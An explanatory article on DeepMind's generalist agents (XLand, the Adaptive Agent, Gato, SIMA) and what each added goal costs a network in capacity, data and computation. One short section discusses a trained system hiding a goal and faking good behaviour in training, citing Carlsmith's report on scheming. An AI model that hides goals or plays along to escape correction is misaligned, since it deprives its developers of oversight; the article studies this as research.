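# Generalist agents trained on very many goals: what XLand, the Adaptive Agent, Gato and SIMA show about the cost of a goal in one network

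## What would it mean for a goal to cost a neural network something?

A generalist agent is an AI system that carries out many different tasks with a single neural network. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind built several between 2021 and 2025, and some accept an astronomically large number of different goals as instructions. A neural network has a limited number of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can measure whether each goal takes up some of that limited capacity, which would mean that a network with very many goals must either be very large or do each of them badly.

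### One network, two goals

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In the systems discussed here, that rule is a neural network that takes in an image of the scene and outputs a movement or a button press. Two common ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts by trial and error, and training increases the total reward it can expect, where the reward is a number the environment returns at each step. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, write this total as Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Imitation learning uses no reward. It trains the network on recorded pairs of a situation and an expert's action, raising the probability that the network gives to the expert's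 action in that situation. The simplest version is called behavioural cloning.

A goal specifies which outcomes count as success. A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) defines this policy as a function π : S × G → A, from a state and a goal to an action, with the goal fixed for the whole episode.

Such a network might control a player in a room with a purple sphere on the left and a patch of orange floor on the right. The player should turn left if the goal is "hold the purple sphere" and right if it is "stand on the orange floor". The image and the weights are the same in both cases, and only the goal input differs.

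The second goal added little, because much of what the network needs for the sphere (picking out objects, steering, getting around walls) also serves for the floor. The network only had to learn to recognise orange floor and stop on it. A third goal, "hold the purple sphere while standing on the orange floor", would presumably add even less. Not every design reuses skills across goals in this way. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, describes Horde, a 2011 system that kept a separate value function (an estimate of future reward) for each goal, so each new goal required another function. Work from 2015 replaced the whole set with a single function that takes the goal as an input, so it was no longer obvious from the design how much each goal added.

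### The agents

DeepMind's agents fall into four families. The XLand agents learned by reinforcement learning in simulated 3D worlds, and a program generated both the worlds and the games played in them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on 700,000 of these games. The sphere and the orange floor come from XLand. A player there receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is met and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 900 steps, so a player whose goal is to hold the sphere collects about 600 before discounting if it picks the sphere up at step 300 and keeps hold of it.

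*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which plays in an extended XLand where some of the rules can be hidden. AdA gets several tries at a task and improves between them through its memory, without changing its weights.

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato by imitation on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

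SIMA also learned by imitation, from recordings of people playing. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes a single agent that follows short written instructions in a range of 3D environments, many of them commercial video games. Its successor, presented in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is built around a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model.

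A network can't set aside separate weights for each goal in a space as large as XLand's. XLand builds its goals by combining elementary conditions such as "the player is near the sphere", and Stooke and colleagues count more than 10^18 distinct goals from about 200 conditions. The largest AdA models have somewhat over 500 million parameters, or about one for every two billion goals. If an agent does well across such a space, it does so by reusing parts of its network, though accepting a goal as input doesn't prove that the agent can achieve it. The number of parameters per goal is therefore a poor measure of what a goal costs. The useful measure is the marginal cost, which is what it takes to add one more goal.

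### Four kinds of cost

A specialist is a network trained on one task or one domain, and a generalist is a network trained on many. A task is a goal together with the world, and any other players, in which the agent must achieve it. The goal "hold the purple sphere" makes an easy task when the sphere lies at the player's feet and a hard one when it is on a ledge two floors up. Researchers score agents on tasks, so they have to measure the cost of a goal through tasks. Capacity is how much different behaviour a network of a given size can hold. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from scores.

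One more goal could cost a network something in four ways.

First, training a network on one more task without making it larger may lower its scores on the old tasks. This is negative transfer, which *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) defines as training on additional tasks making performance worse. For example, in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), a single model learned to predict what happens next in 26 Atari games. It made larger errors than single-game models with the same number of parameters, since each of those could use all its parameters for one game.

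The cost of a goal could also be measured in parameters. If adding the goal lowers the scores on earlier goals, a larger network might restore those scores, and the cost would be the parameters added.

A goal can also require more training experience, in the form of hours of play, recordings or text. The amount needed can be lower than one would guess, because experience with one goal can teach another. Suppose the player sets out for the purple sphere, misses it and ends up on the orange floor. The failed attempt still demonstrates how to reach the floor. Reusing failures in this way is called hindsight learning, and the *Autotelic Agents* survey credits it with dramatically improving the efficiency of goal-conditioned training.

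Finally, a goal could cost computation at the moment of acting, if the network had to do more arithmetic before each move.

A designer can often reduce one of these costs by increasing another. The best worked-out case comes from language models, with languages in the place of goals. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the loss (the prediction error) on each language. One term in the formula shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as the training text grows, and both depend on the number of languages. To serve four times as many languages at the same quality with the least total computation, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text. The text per language falls by about 32%, because training on some languages improves performance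 on others. Going from 10 languages to 40 therefore takes 40% more parameters, or roughly 1.3% of the original model for each new language. Most of the cost in this case is in training computation, the product of model size and amount of text, which rises to about 3.8 times its original level.

Languages resemble one another more than arbitrary goals might, so we can't assume these numbers hold for agents. But we should still consider all of a goal's costs together.

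### The gap between specialist and generalist

Points lost are the easiest cost to write down. Let S_i(P) be the score on task i of a specialist with P parameters, and G_i(N, P) the score on the same task of a generalist with P parameters trained on N tasks. The gap is

gap_i(N, P) = S_i(P) − G_i(N, P)

A generalist with N = 1 is a specialist, so the gap between the specialist's and the generalist's scores on task i starts at zero. Each added task then raises or lowers the generalist's score, and the gap at N tasks is the net drop. Dividing the gap by N − 1 gives the average cost to task i of each added task. The specialist's score does not depend on N, so comparing two generalists of the same size is enough to measure the cost of going from 10 tasks to 20.

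Suppose a network trained on 10 tasks succeeds 80% of the time on average, and a network of the same size trained on those 10 and another 10 succeeds 76% of the time. The average has dropped by 4 points, or 0.4 points for each added task. But if the agent tries every task once, the expected number of successes rises from 10 × 0.80 = 8 to 20 × 0.76 = 15.2. The total would fall only if the average sank below 40%. Adding the tasks therefore hurts someone who cares only about the original ten, but it nearly doubles the successes for someone who wants all twenty.

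The two averages also don't show whether performance on the old tasks fell. The old ten may have stayed at 80% while the new ten, being harder, came in at 72%, which again gives an average of 76%. Or the old ten may have fallen to 72% while the new ten, being easy, reached 80%. We can tell these cases apart only by comparing scores on the original ten before and after adding the new tasks.

If specialists score 85%, the average gap grows from 5 points at N = 10 to 9 points at N = 20. If a network twice as large brought all twenty tasks back to 80%, the ten new tasks would have cost P parameters, or P/10 each. The gap might then be 6 points rather than 5, because the fair comparison would be with specialists of the larger size, which might score 86%.

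In practice the gap tends to shrink as P grows. *MoEMB* (2026) compares specialists with generalists among embedding models, which turn text and images into lists of numbers for search. With 2 billion parameters the specialists averaged 66.88 and the generalist 63.85, a gap of about 3.0 points. With 9 billion the gap was 1.9, even though the specialists had improved too. The gap can even reverse, with the generalist doing better. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) measure the difference in loss between a model for one language pair and a model for several, as a fraction of the one-pair model's loss. For a pair with 15 million example sentences, a fifth of all the training data, they found severe interference at 11 and 44 million parameters, none at 176 million, and a clear benefit from the other languages at 705 million.

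One reason for the pattern is that a network trained on one task eventually stops benefiting from extra size. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), single-task performance stopped improving at around 64 million parameters, while a network trained on many tasks was still improving beyond 250 million.

However, a measured gap is only as reliable as the specialists used for comparison. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) reports a gap of 26.0 points, averaged over ten objects that a robot hand had to handle, or nearly 3 points for every object added. An unknown part of that gap comes from worse inputs, because the specialists received privileged information about the state of the scene while the generalist had to work from its sensors. SIMA beat agents specialised in a single environment by 67% on average, a negative gap, but it had the advantage of also training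 on the recordings from all the other environments. The formula measures the net effect of sharing a network, which combines crowding with help from other tasks.

### Computation per action

A network of fixed size does about the same amount of arithmetic for each action, however many goals it trained on. To produce an output, the computer passes the input through the layers in turn, multiplying by each layer's weights. The number of multiplications depends on the number and width of the layers and the length of the input. Training on a goal involving the orange floor as well as one involving the sphere changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, and multiplying by 0.7 takes no longer than multiplying by 0.3.

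Adding goals can still increase computation indirectly if they require a larger network. Reed and colleagues kept Gato at about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot arm in real time, at 20 actions a second. If more tasks had required a much larger network, the arm would have had to wait for its output. Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and computation by storing many parameters but using only a fraction of them on any one input. One of the models in *MoEMB* has 35 billion parameters in total and 3.1 billion active at a time. Its gap between specialist and generalist was 1.1 points, smaller than that of the 9-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters on every input.

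The exception is a network that writes out reasoning before it acts. SIMA 2 can produce internal reasoning, dialogue or actions at any step, and the model determines which. Models of this kind generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network, so fifty tokens of reasoning mean roughly fifty more passes before the agent acts. The extra computation depends on how much reasoning the current goal requires, and the other goals the network could pursue add nothing to it.

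### Why AI safety researchers ask

People who study AI safety worry that a trained system might have a hidden goal, different from the one its developers intended, and behave well enough in training to keep it. Some reply that training would remove such a goal, because it uses resources that the network could otherwise use to score well. The strength of that reply depends on how much of the network's resources the goal uses.

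Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, considers the extra computation that a hidden goal requires. A system with such a goal has to work out that playing along serves it, a step that a straightforward system can skip. Carlsmith imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that the extra reasoning takes at least ten of them. He weighs this against the possibility that a hidden goal is simpler for the network to represent than the intended one. He tentatively judges, without good quantitative estimates, that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

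## How did the XLand agents learn hundreds of thousands of games with one set of weights?

XLand has very many goals, and each has an exact definition. These conditions make it easiest to study how much of a network a goal uses up. Stooke and colleagues trained an agent there in 2021 without any human examples, so everything it could do came from the games and the order in which training presented them.

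### Worlds, players and goals

A program builds every XLand world from tiles. Flat tiles come at six heights, and ramps connect neighbouring heights. The program fills a rectangular grid one square at a time, ruling out any tile that would no longer fit its neighbours. A 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10^16 layouts. The program then scatters movable objects over the floor, in 12 kinds that combine three colours (black, purple and yellow) with four shapes (cube, sphere, pyramid and slab).

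The team also used an evolutionary process to generate worlds that were hard to navigate. It began with an open room and an agent whose only goal was to be near a yellow cube. The program repeatedly altered a world and kept the new version if the agent reached the cube in at least one of 100 attempts but in fewer than half. As the agent improved, easy worlds dropped out, and long routes, forks and narrow ledges became common.

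Up to three players share a world, and each carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started. An episode lasts two minutes of game time.

The network receives a 72-by-96-pixel colour image of the agent's view, the agent's last action, its goal, and a few readings about its motion and anything it is holding. It does not receive the other players' goals or the agent's reward, so it has to infer from the image whether the agent has met its goal.

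The building block of a goal is a predicate, a statement about two things in the world that is either true or false. XLand has four relations: a player holds an object, one thing is near another (within a metre), one thing has a clear view of another, and a player or object is on a floor of a certain colour. Applied to the players, objects and floors, these give 212 predicates. An option is a set of predicates joined by AND, and a goal is a set of options joined by OR. The reward for goal g in state s is

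r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s)

where φ_ij(s) equals 1 if predicate j of option i is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The minimum over an option's predicates is 1 only when all of them are true. The maximum over options is 1 when at least one option is complete.

One goal in the paper is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The table gives the reward for this goal in four situations.

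| Situation | Holding purple sphere | Near yellow sphere | Seeing opponent | Opponent not holding yellow sphere | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player carries the purple sphere to the yellow one, with the opponent out of sight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player stands empty-handed by the yellow sphere and watches the opponent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere beside the player | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
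| Player holds the purple sphere by the yellow one and watches the opponent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completing both options gives no more reward than completing one. In the third situation, the player can either fetch the purple sphere or tag the opponent to make it let go of the yellow one. Which is better depends on how far away the purple sphere is and how the opponent plays.

A game assigns a goal to each player. In two-player hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is to stay out of the opponent's sight. Each of these goals is a single predicate.

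DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the announcement of the work, describes the goal as text. But the paper's appendix describes it as a matrix of numbers in which each row is an option and each entry marks a predicate as required, forbidden or absent, together with codes for the relations, colours and shapes. A reader commenting on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that it is easy to overestimate the result by imagining that the agent understands language. Because the XLand agent received its goals with their logical structure already laid out, it used none of its network's capacity to learn to read.

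### A memory that does not contain the goal

A convolutional network reduces the image to 256 numbers. These go into an LSTM, a recurrent network whose internal state serves as the agent's memory from one step to the next. The LSTM never receives the goal, so its state has to hold whatever might be useful for any goal, such as where the purple sphere was or which way the ramp lies.

The goal enters afterwards, through what Stooke and colleagues call the goal-attention module. One small network converts the goal matrix into a list of 256 numbers. Another predicts, from the LSTM's state, which of the goal's predicates are currently true. The module combines the two into a query and compares it with each part of the LSTM's state. It weights the parts by how well they match and passes the weighted mixture to the layers that choose the action. If the goal is to hold the purple sphere, the weights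 should favour what the state holds about the sphere, while the goal of standing on the orange floor produces a different mixture of the same state.

The module makes a separate query for the whole goal and for each of its options, and it estimates the future reward, or value, that the agent could expect from each. Its design relies on a simple fact about goals joined by OR. A player who ignores all options but one still collects, under the whole goal, every reward that the one option pays. So for the best possible policy,

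V*(g) ≥ max_i V*(g_i)

where g_i is option i treated as a goal of its own. If the network estimates a higher value for option 2 than for the whole goal, then one of its estimates is wrong, and if the error lies in the estimate for the whole goal, the agent would do better by acting as though option 2 were its only goal. The module makes this switch, and an extra training term pulls its answer for the whole goal toward its answer for the better option.

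Stooke and colleagues show an agent switching between options in one episode. The agent had three options, and it first tried to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. About two and a half seconds in, a yellow sphere came into view. Another option was to put the pyramid near that sphere. The estimated value of that option rose sharply, and the agent carried the pyramid there.

This layout keeps the computation per goal low. For a goal with three options, the module runs four times with the same weights, while the convolutional network and the LSTM run only once. The agent can also switch goals without having its memory wiped. In a test on 500 simple tasks, the team changed the goal a third of the way through a lengthened episode, which never happened in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well as a copy whose memory was wiped when the goal changed. The team suggests this is because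 the agent's memory is separate from the goal.

The network is small by current standards, with roughly three or four million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest AdA models. The appendix gives no total, so this is a rough count from the layer sizes it lists (two LSTM layers of 256 units each, and mostly 256 units elsewhere).

### Why ordinary training failed

The core of the training is V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, the network estimates how much reward is still to come. V-MPO compares these estimates with the reward the agent went on to earn and selects the half of the steps that did best relative to the estimate. It then makes the actions in that half more likely, with the largest increases where the reward most exceeded the estimate. V-MPO also limits how much one update can change the policy, so that a lucky run doesn't distort it.

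On a fixed distribution of XLand tasks, this alone did not succeed. An untrained agent scores nothing at all on most hard tasks, and if the reward is always zero no action looks better than any other. On very easy tasks it scores well whatever it does, which teaches it just as little. The team's main remedy was a filter that checks each proposed task against the agent's present ability. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it meets three conditions:

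- The agent rarely scores high: Pr[R_agent > m_s] < m_solved.
- The agent nearly always beats the random policy by some margin: Pr[R_agent > R_random + m_>] > m_>cont.
- The random policy does badly on average: E[R_random] < m_cont.

R is the total reward in an episode, from 0 to 900, and the m's are adjustable thresholds. The paper's example values are m_s = 450, m_solved = 0.1, m_> = 2, m_>cont = 0.9 and m_cont = 5.

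The filter keeps tasks that the agent can do, but not yet well. Suppose the goal is to hold the purple sphere. If the sphere lies at the player's feet, the agent scores close to 900 every time and the task fails the first condition. If it is on a ledge that the agent has never reached, the agent scores 0, no better than random, and the task fails the second. If it is behind a wall, and the agent scores between 50 and 400 on each of its ten attempts while the random policy almost never finds it, the task passes. Once the agent finds the sphere quickly enough to score above 450, the task no longer qualifies.

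The games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although the filter was not explicitly designed to cause either change. From the third generation onward, the training tasks had much stronger co-players and goals with fewer options. The number of predicates the agent had to change before it earned any reward rose gradually during training.

### Self reward-play, populations and generations

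The agent also had little reason to explore, because it can't observe its reward and could lose one it was already receiving by disturbing the world. Self reward-play removes this risk by rewarding the agent for change. It replaces the usual reward r_t with |r_t − r_(t−1)|, which is 1 whenever the agent's goal goes from unmet to met or from met to unmet. The discount drops to zero after each change, so the agent's return depends only on how soon it causes the next one.

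A player with the purple-sphere goal earns a point for picking the sphere up, another for putting it down, and another for picking it up again. Holding it for 600 steps earns only one point. This training teaches an agent to reach its goals but not to maintain them, and Stooke and colleagues used it only for the first two of five generations.

Each generation was a population of agents trained side by side, each with its own learning rate and filter thresholds, using a method called population based training. Every 100 million steps, a program compared the agents on tasks that were not in the training set. In the later generations, one agent replaced another if it scored at least as well on all three summary measures and more than 1% better on their sum. The program copied the stronger agent's network, thresholds and current set of tasks to the weaker one, then randomly moved some of the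 copied settings up or down. A threshold that is useful early in training may stall the agent later, and this procedure adjusts it without anyone having to schedule the change in advance.

The best agent of each generation became the teacher for the next. For its first four billion steps, each new agent trained partly to match the teacher's choice of action, a technique called distillation. The matching applied only at steps where the agent was not already earning a reward, so it helped the agent find rewards but left it free to improve on what the teacher did after finding them. The teachers also joined the pool of co-players, so opponents got better from one generation to the next.

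DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps. Each agent trained at 50,000 steps per second on eight of Google's TPU chips, which works out to about 46 days of training.

### How to score an agent on games with different maximum rewards

A reward of 300 may be excellent in one game and poor in another. In hide and seek between evenly matched players, neither can expect a reward near 900, but a player who starts next to the sphere it must hold can get almost that much. A plain average across games would be dominated by those where high rewards are possible, and it would hide complete failures if there were few of them.

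Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score in each game by a reference score, which is the score that the best mixture of their previously trained agents could secure against the least favourable co-players. Game theorists call this the value of a Nash equilibrium. A normalised score of 100% means that the new agent did as well as that mixture, and a higher score means that it did better.

They then sorted the normalised scores from worst to best and read off percentiles. If an agent's score at the 10th percentile is 80%, it earned at least 80% of the reference on nine tenths of the games. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile from 0 to 50 and strictly better at one or more. Because the comparison stops at 50, high scores on a minority of games can't make up for failure on the rest. Participation, a separate measure, is the share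 of tasks on which the agent earns any reward, even on just one step out of 900.

The test set had 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, each played with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The co-players included one that never moved, one that acted at random and several agents from earlier stages of the project. Goals had at most three options of at most three predicates each. The team held the test games out of training and rejected any training game that matched one, even if the objects had different colours.

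### What the final agent could and could not do

The fifth-generation agent participated in 95% of the test set. It scored 82% of the reference at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. The charts in DeepMind's announcement show 94% for participation and 110% for the median. At the end of the second generation, participation was already 91%, but the 10th percentile was only 23% and the median 79%. Most of the later training improved the agent at games it could already play a little.

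On a few percent of the tasks, none of the agents ever scored. Stooke and colleagues examined these tasks and concluded that a human could not have scored either. Some required the agent to make the co-player hold an object, which no player can force another to do. Others required it to put the co-player on a certain floor, which the physics of the game can make impossible. One task split a similar demand across two predicates, and in another a rare simulation bug had left an object out of reach. With these tasks removed, participation was 100%. The team based its conclusion on the game's rules and physics, and reports no trial in which people attempted the tasks.

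The agent may have failed tasks in the test set because they were impossible, but it also lacked the skill that similar, possible tasks require. One of the 42 tasks the team wrote by hand asked the agent to lead the co-player to a particular floor when the co-player's policy was to follow the agent around. The agent only had to walk there, but it never scored.

The agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks. The six failures included one where it had to cross a wide gap to reach an object and one where it had to build a way up to a higher floor. In a similar task with a chasm, it walked into the gap and stayed there. None of its training worlds had a place it couldn't get out of.

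Where it succeeded, the last generation often played differently from the one before. In one task that neither agent had trained on, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither in its grip nor on the floor at the bottom. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, and it often pinned the sphere against a wall and collected reward for the rest of the episode. In hide and seek, which was also new to both, the earlier agent found its opponent and then stood still, while the later one kept following it.

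### Removing one part at a time

The team repeated the training with parts removed to find out which ones mattered. In the early stage, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either the task filter or self reward-play lowered this a great deal. Without both of these and the special discount, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

For the later stage they used a set-up like that of the third generation, trained each agent for 20 billion steps, and compared scores at the 10th percentile:

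- Replacing population based training with eight agents on fixed settings cut the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network cut it by about another 30%. If both cuts are proportional, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the full score remained.
- Removing only the task filter cut it by about 65%.

In one comparison, the fourth generation kept training for an extra period as long as the fifth generation's training. The fifth still performed better, so starting a new network with a teacher helped more than training the old one for longer.

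The filter adds no weights to the network that plays the games. An agent trained without it had as many parameters and the same space of games as one trained with it, but scored about a third as much on the hardest games. The weaker agent's network was therefore large enough to score much higher. Low scores across many goals can come from poor training, so they are evidence that a network is too small only once poor training has been ruled out.

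### What a game cost

The 18% shortfall at the 10th percentile doesn't measure how much performance is lost by learning so many games at once, because the reference agents were themselves generalists of various kinds. Some had trained on only part of the task space, such as games with a single predicate. Measuring the gap defined earlier would require training a separate network of the same size on each game.

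Suppose the reference earns 300 on some game and the new agent earns 336, a normalised score of 112%. That score would be the same whether a specialist could have earned 340, so that sharing the network lost only 4 points, or 600, so that it lost 264 points, or 44% of the specialist's score. The agent's normalised scores were also highest on the most competitive games and on those with many predicates. Stooke and colleagues take this as a sign that their method helps most where games are hardest. But reference agents that had trained on simpler games would be weak on these harder ones, which would also raise the scores.

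The hand-written tasks give a crude upper limit on how many points the agent loses by playing every game with one set of weights. The agent averaged 585 on them, and no agent can earn more than 900, so perfect specialists would be ahead by at most 315 points. Divided over 700,000 training games, that is less than a thousandth of a point per game. The limit is loose because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects, and because the agent had never trained on these tasks, so part of the shortfall comes from unfamiliarity. The per-game figure is also an average, and most of the loss could have come from the first thousand games.

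The second possibility is quite likely, since the games are far from independent. The team's generator produced many of them by changing the colours of objects in an existing game. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere" count as two games, so the 700,000 figure overstates how many different things the agent learned.

Averaged over 700,000 games, 200 billion steps come to about 286,000 steps per game, or roughly 320 episodes, which would take a person about ten and a half hours to play. The team also trained new agents from scratch on single hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, about 350 times as much, and most of them never earned any reward. These agents are the closest to specialists in the paper, but they are poor substitutes because they had neither the task filter nor a teacher, and each trained for only half an hour. Their results show how hard it is to learn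 an XLand game from scratch, but how well a properly trained specialist would play remains unknown.

Stooke and colleagues did not train the same network on fewer games, or larger and smaller networks on the same games. Those two experiments would have directly measured how much network capacity each additional game requires. The Adaptive Agents Team later varied both network size and the number of tasks, in an extended environment called XLand 2.0.

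## What did the Adaptive Agent gain from a larger network and more tasks?

The Adaptive Agents Team found that a larger network and a larger pool of training tasks each raised AdA's scores on tasks it had not trained on. We can learn little from this about the cost of a goal, because the goal accounts for very little of the difference between XLand 2.0 tasks.

### Rules that transform objects

XLand 2.0 keeps the 3D worlds of the original and adds production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", and a list of objects to create, which may be empty. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and any listed objects appear.

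A player whose goal is to hold a purple sphere may therefore start in a world without one and have to make it, perhaps by carrying a yellow sphere to a black cube. The player may also have to discover this rule, because a task can hide its rules in three ways. The task can hide a whole rule, so that the player knows only that a rule exists. It can hide one object wherever that object occurs in the rules. Or it can hide the relation in a condition, so that the player knows which two objects matter but not whether to put them near each other or hold one of them.

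The task generator picks a goal at random, then works backwards, adding a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to produce the objects in the goal. It scatters up to ten distractor objects and adds dead-end rules, which can consume something the player needs and produce something useless. It then chooses at random what to hide. In a hand-written task called *Wrong Pair Disappears*, the player must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

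The team estimates that the space holds at least 10^40 tasks. Almost all of this variety comes from the rules, the objects and what the player can't see, and hardly any from the goals. The original XLand joined several predicates with AND and OR, but a goal in XLand 2.0 is a single relation (touching, near, holding or seeing), possibly negated, between two things. With 12 kinds of object plus the player, a single-player game can have at most 4 × 2 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 different goals. Each rule's condition also has the same form as a goal, so a chain of four rules works like four subgoals that the player must discover and achieve in order.

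### Learning with fixed weights

AdA trains by meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for learning quickly. An episode consists of one to six trials of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds (75 to 300 steps). The world returns to its initial state at the start of each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed during the episode.

Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward across all trials. An agent that tries an unfamiliar pair of objects in the first trial, and returns to that pair in the second if it worked, gets more reward than one that starts over each time. Training therefore favours weights that use memory this way. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA receives its own reward as an input, so it can tell when something has worked.

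At each step, the network condenses the image, the goal, the visible rules, the last action and the last reward into one list of numbers. Only 8 of the numbers it condenses represent the goal, and 256 represent the rules. The list then goes to a Transformer-XL, which stores its internal results from earlier steps and draws on the most relevant ones at each new step. AdA normally stores 300 steps. Each of its six layers uses results that already summarise earlier ones, so in theory the memory reaches back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps.

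A plain recurrent network, which compresses the whole past into a single state of fixed size, failed to adapt from trial to trial even with the same total number of parameters as the Transformer (76 million). Giving it access to stored past states closed most of the gap with the Transformer.

The learning algorithm is Muesli. A small recurrent model starts from the Transformer's output and predicts the reward, the value and the agent's action probabilities for the current step and the next four. Training moves the reward and value predictions towards what the agent experienced. It moves the action probabilities towards a version of the current policy that gives more weight to actions with higher estimated returns.

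### Choosing tasks

The team compared two methods of choosing training tasks. One of them, no-op filtering, adapts the XLand task filter. It compares the agent with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random. It also requires the agent's scores to vary from run to run, and it accepts tasks on which the agent already does well in up to five of its ten runs. The agent then trains on each accepted task for 30 episodes.

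Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks where the agent seems to have most left to learn. It measures this by the error in the agent's value estimates,

|r_t + γ v_(t+1) − v_t|

where v_t is the agent's estimate at step t of the reward still to come, and r_t and γ are the reward and the discount, as before. If the agent expected little and then picked up the purple sphere, the error is large. The method uses only errors from the last trial, since in earlier trials an agent that is still exploring will be surprised often, even if it is playing well. One time in five, the program trains the agent on a task from the archive. Otherwise it draws a new task and adds it to the archive if its error is larger than the smallest one there.

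Both methods did much better than drawing tasks at random. Prioritised level replay did best when the agent had many trials, and the team used it for the main agents. The single-player agent had 169 million Transformer parameters (353 million in total) and trained for 100 billion steps. Training took five weeks on 64 TPU chips, including a week for its teacher, and the agent was still improving at the end. The agent that also learned two-player cooperative tasks had 265 million Transformer parameters and trained for 70 billion steps.

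### The scaling experiments

The team tested its agents on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, none of which had the same goal and rules as a training task. It also fine-tuned a copy of AdA on the test tasks. An agent's score on a task is its reward in the last trial divided by the best reward that copy got on the task, which puts all the tasks on a common scale. The team reports the median score and the 20th percentile.

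The table shows what the team changed in each experiment and what it held fixed. Parameter counts are for the Transformer alone.

| What changed | Transformer parameters | Training tasks available | Memory reach (steps) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Seven sizes, 6 to 265 million | 25 billion | 1,800 | 75 billion |
| Memory length | 23 million | 200 million | 600, 1,800, 3,000 or 4,200 | 25 billion |
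| Number of tasks | 23 or 75 million | 200 million or 25 billion | 1,800 | 25 billion |
| Complexity of tasks | 6 to 75 million | 4,000 varied worlds, or one empty room with 5,000 object layouts, each with 50,000 games | 1,800 | 23 billion |
| Help from a teacher | 23 or 265 million | Half single-player, half two-player | 1,800 | 22 billion |

**Network size.** Scores rose with network size, at the median and especially at the 20th percentile. The larger networks had wider layers but not a longer memory, because all the networks had six layers. Scores rose more steeply with size when the agent had more trials, so the extra parameters improved AdA's adaptation more than its first attempt.

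The team plotted −log(1 − y) against log P, where y is the score and P the number of Transformer parameters, and the points fell roughly on straight lines. A straight line on these axes means that

1 − y = C × P^(−b)

with constants C and b. The shortfall from the reference shrinks by the same proportion each time the network doubles. If b were 0.3, for example, doubling the network would multiply the shortfall by 2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81, taking a score of 0.60 to about 0.68. Halving the shortfall would take a network ten times as large. The lines weren't exactly straight, and the team notes that none of the networks had finished improving. It trained each size only once, after finding small differences between five copies of the agent with different random starting weights.

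The largest network also needs about 37 times as much arithmetic as the smallest to choose one action. When networks were compared after equal amounts of total computation, scores peaked at 57 million Transformer parameters and fell for larger networks. In that comparison, the smallest network completed 97 billion training steps and the largest only 5 billion, of which the first 4 billion included a teacher's help. The team suspects that its hardware ran the larger networks inefficiently when they chose actions one at a time. When it counted only the computation for updating the weights, larger networks still did better, though by less.

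*Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar rise from 32 to 308 million parameters on recorded data from many environments, then an apparent plateau up to 736 million.

Longer memory raised scores, again most at the low percentiles. Five trials take at most 1,500 steps, so an agent with a memory of 1,800 steps could already look back over all of them. Scores on five trials still improved when memory grew to 4,200 steps. The team's explanation is that it is easier for the Transformer to use stored results directly than to recover information merged into later ones. Unlike a larger network, longer memory still raised scores when the team compared agents after equal total computation.

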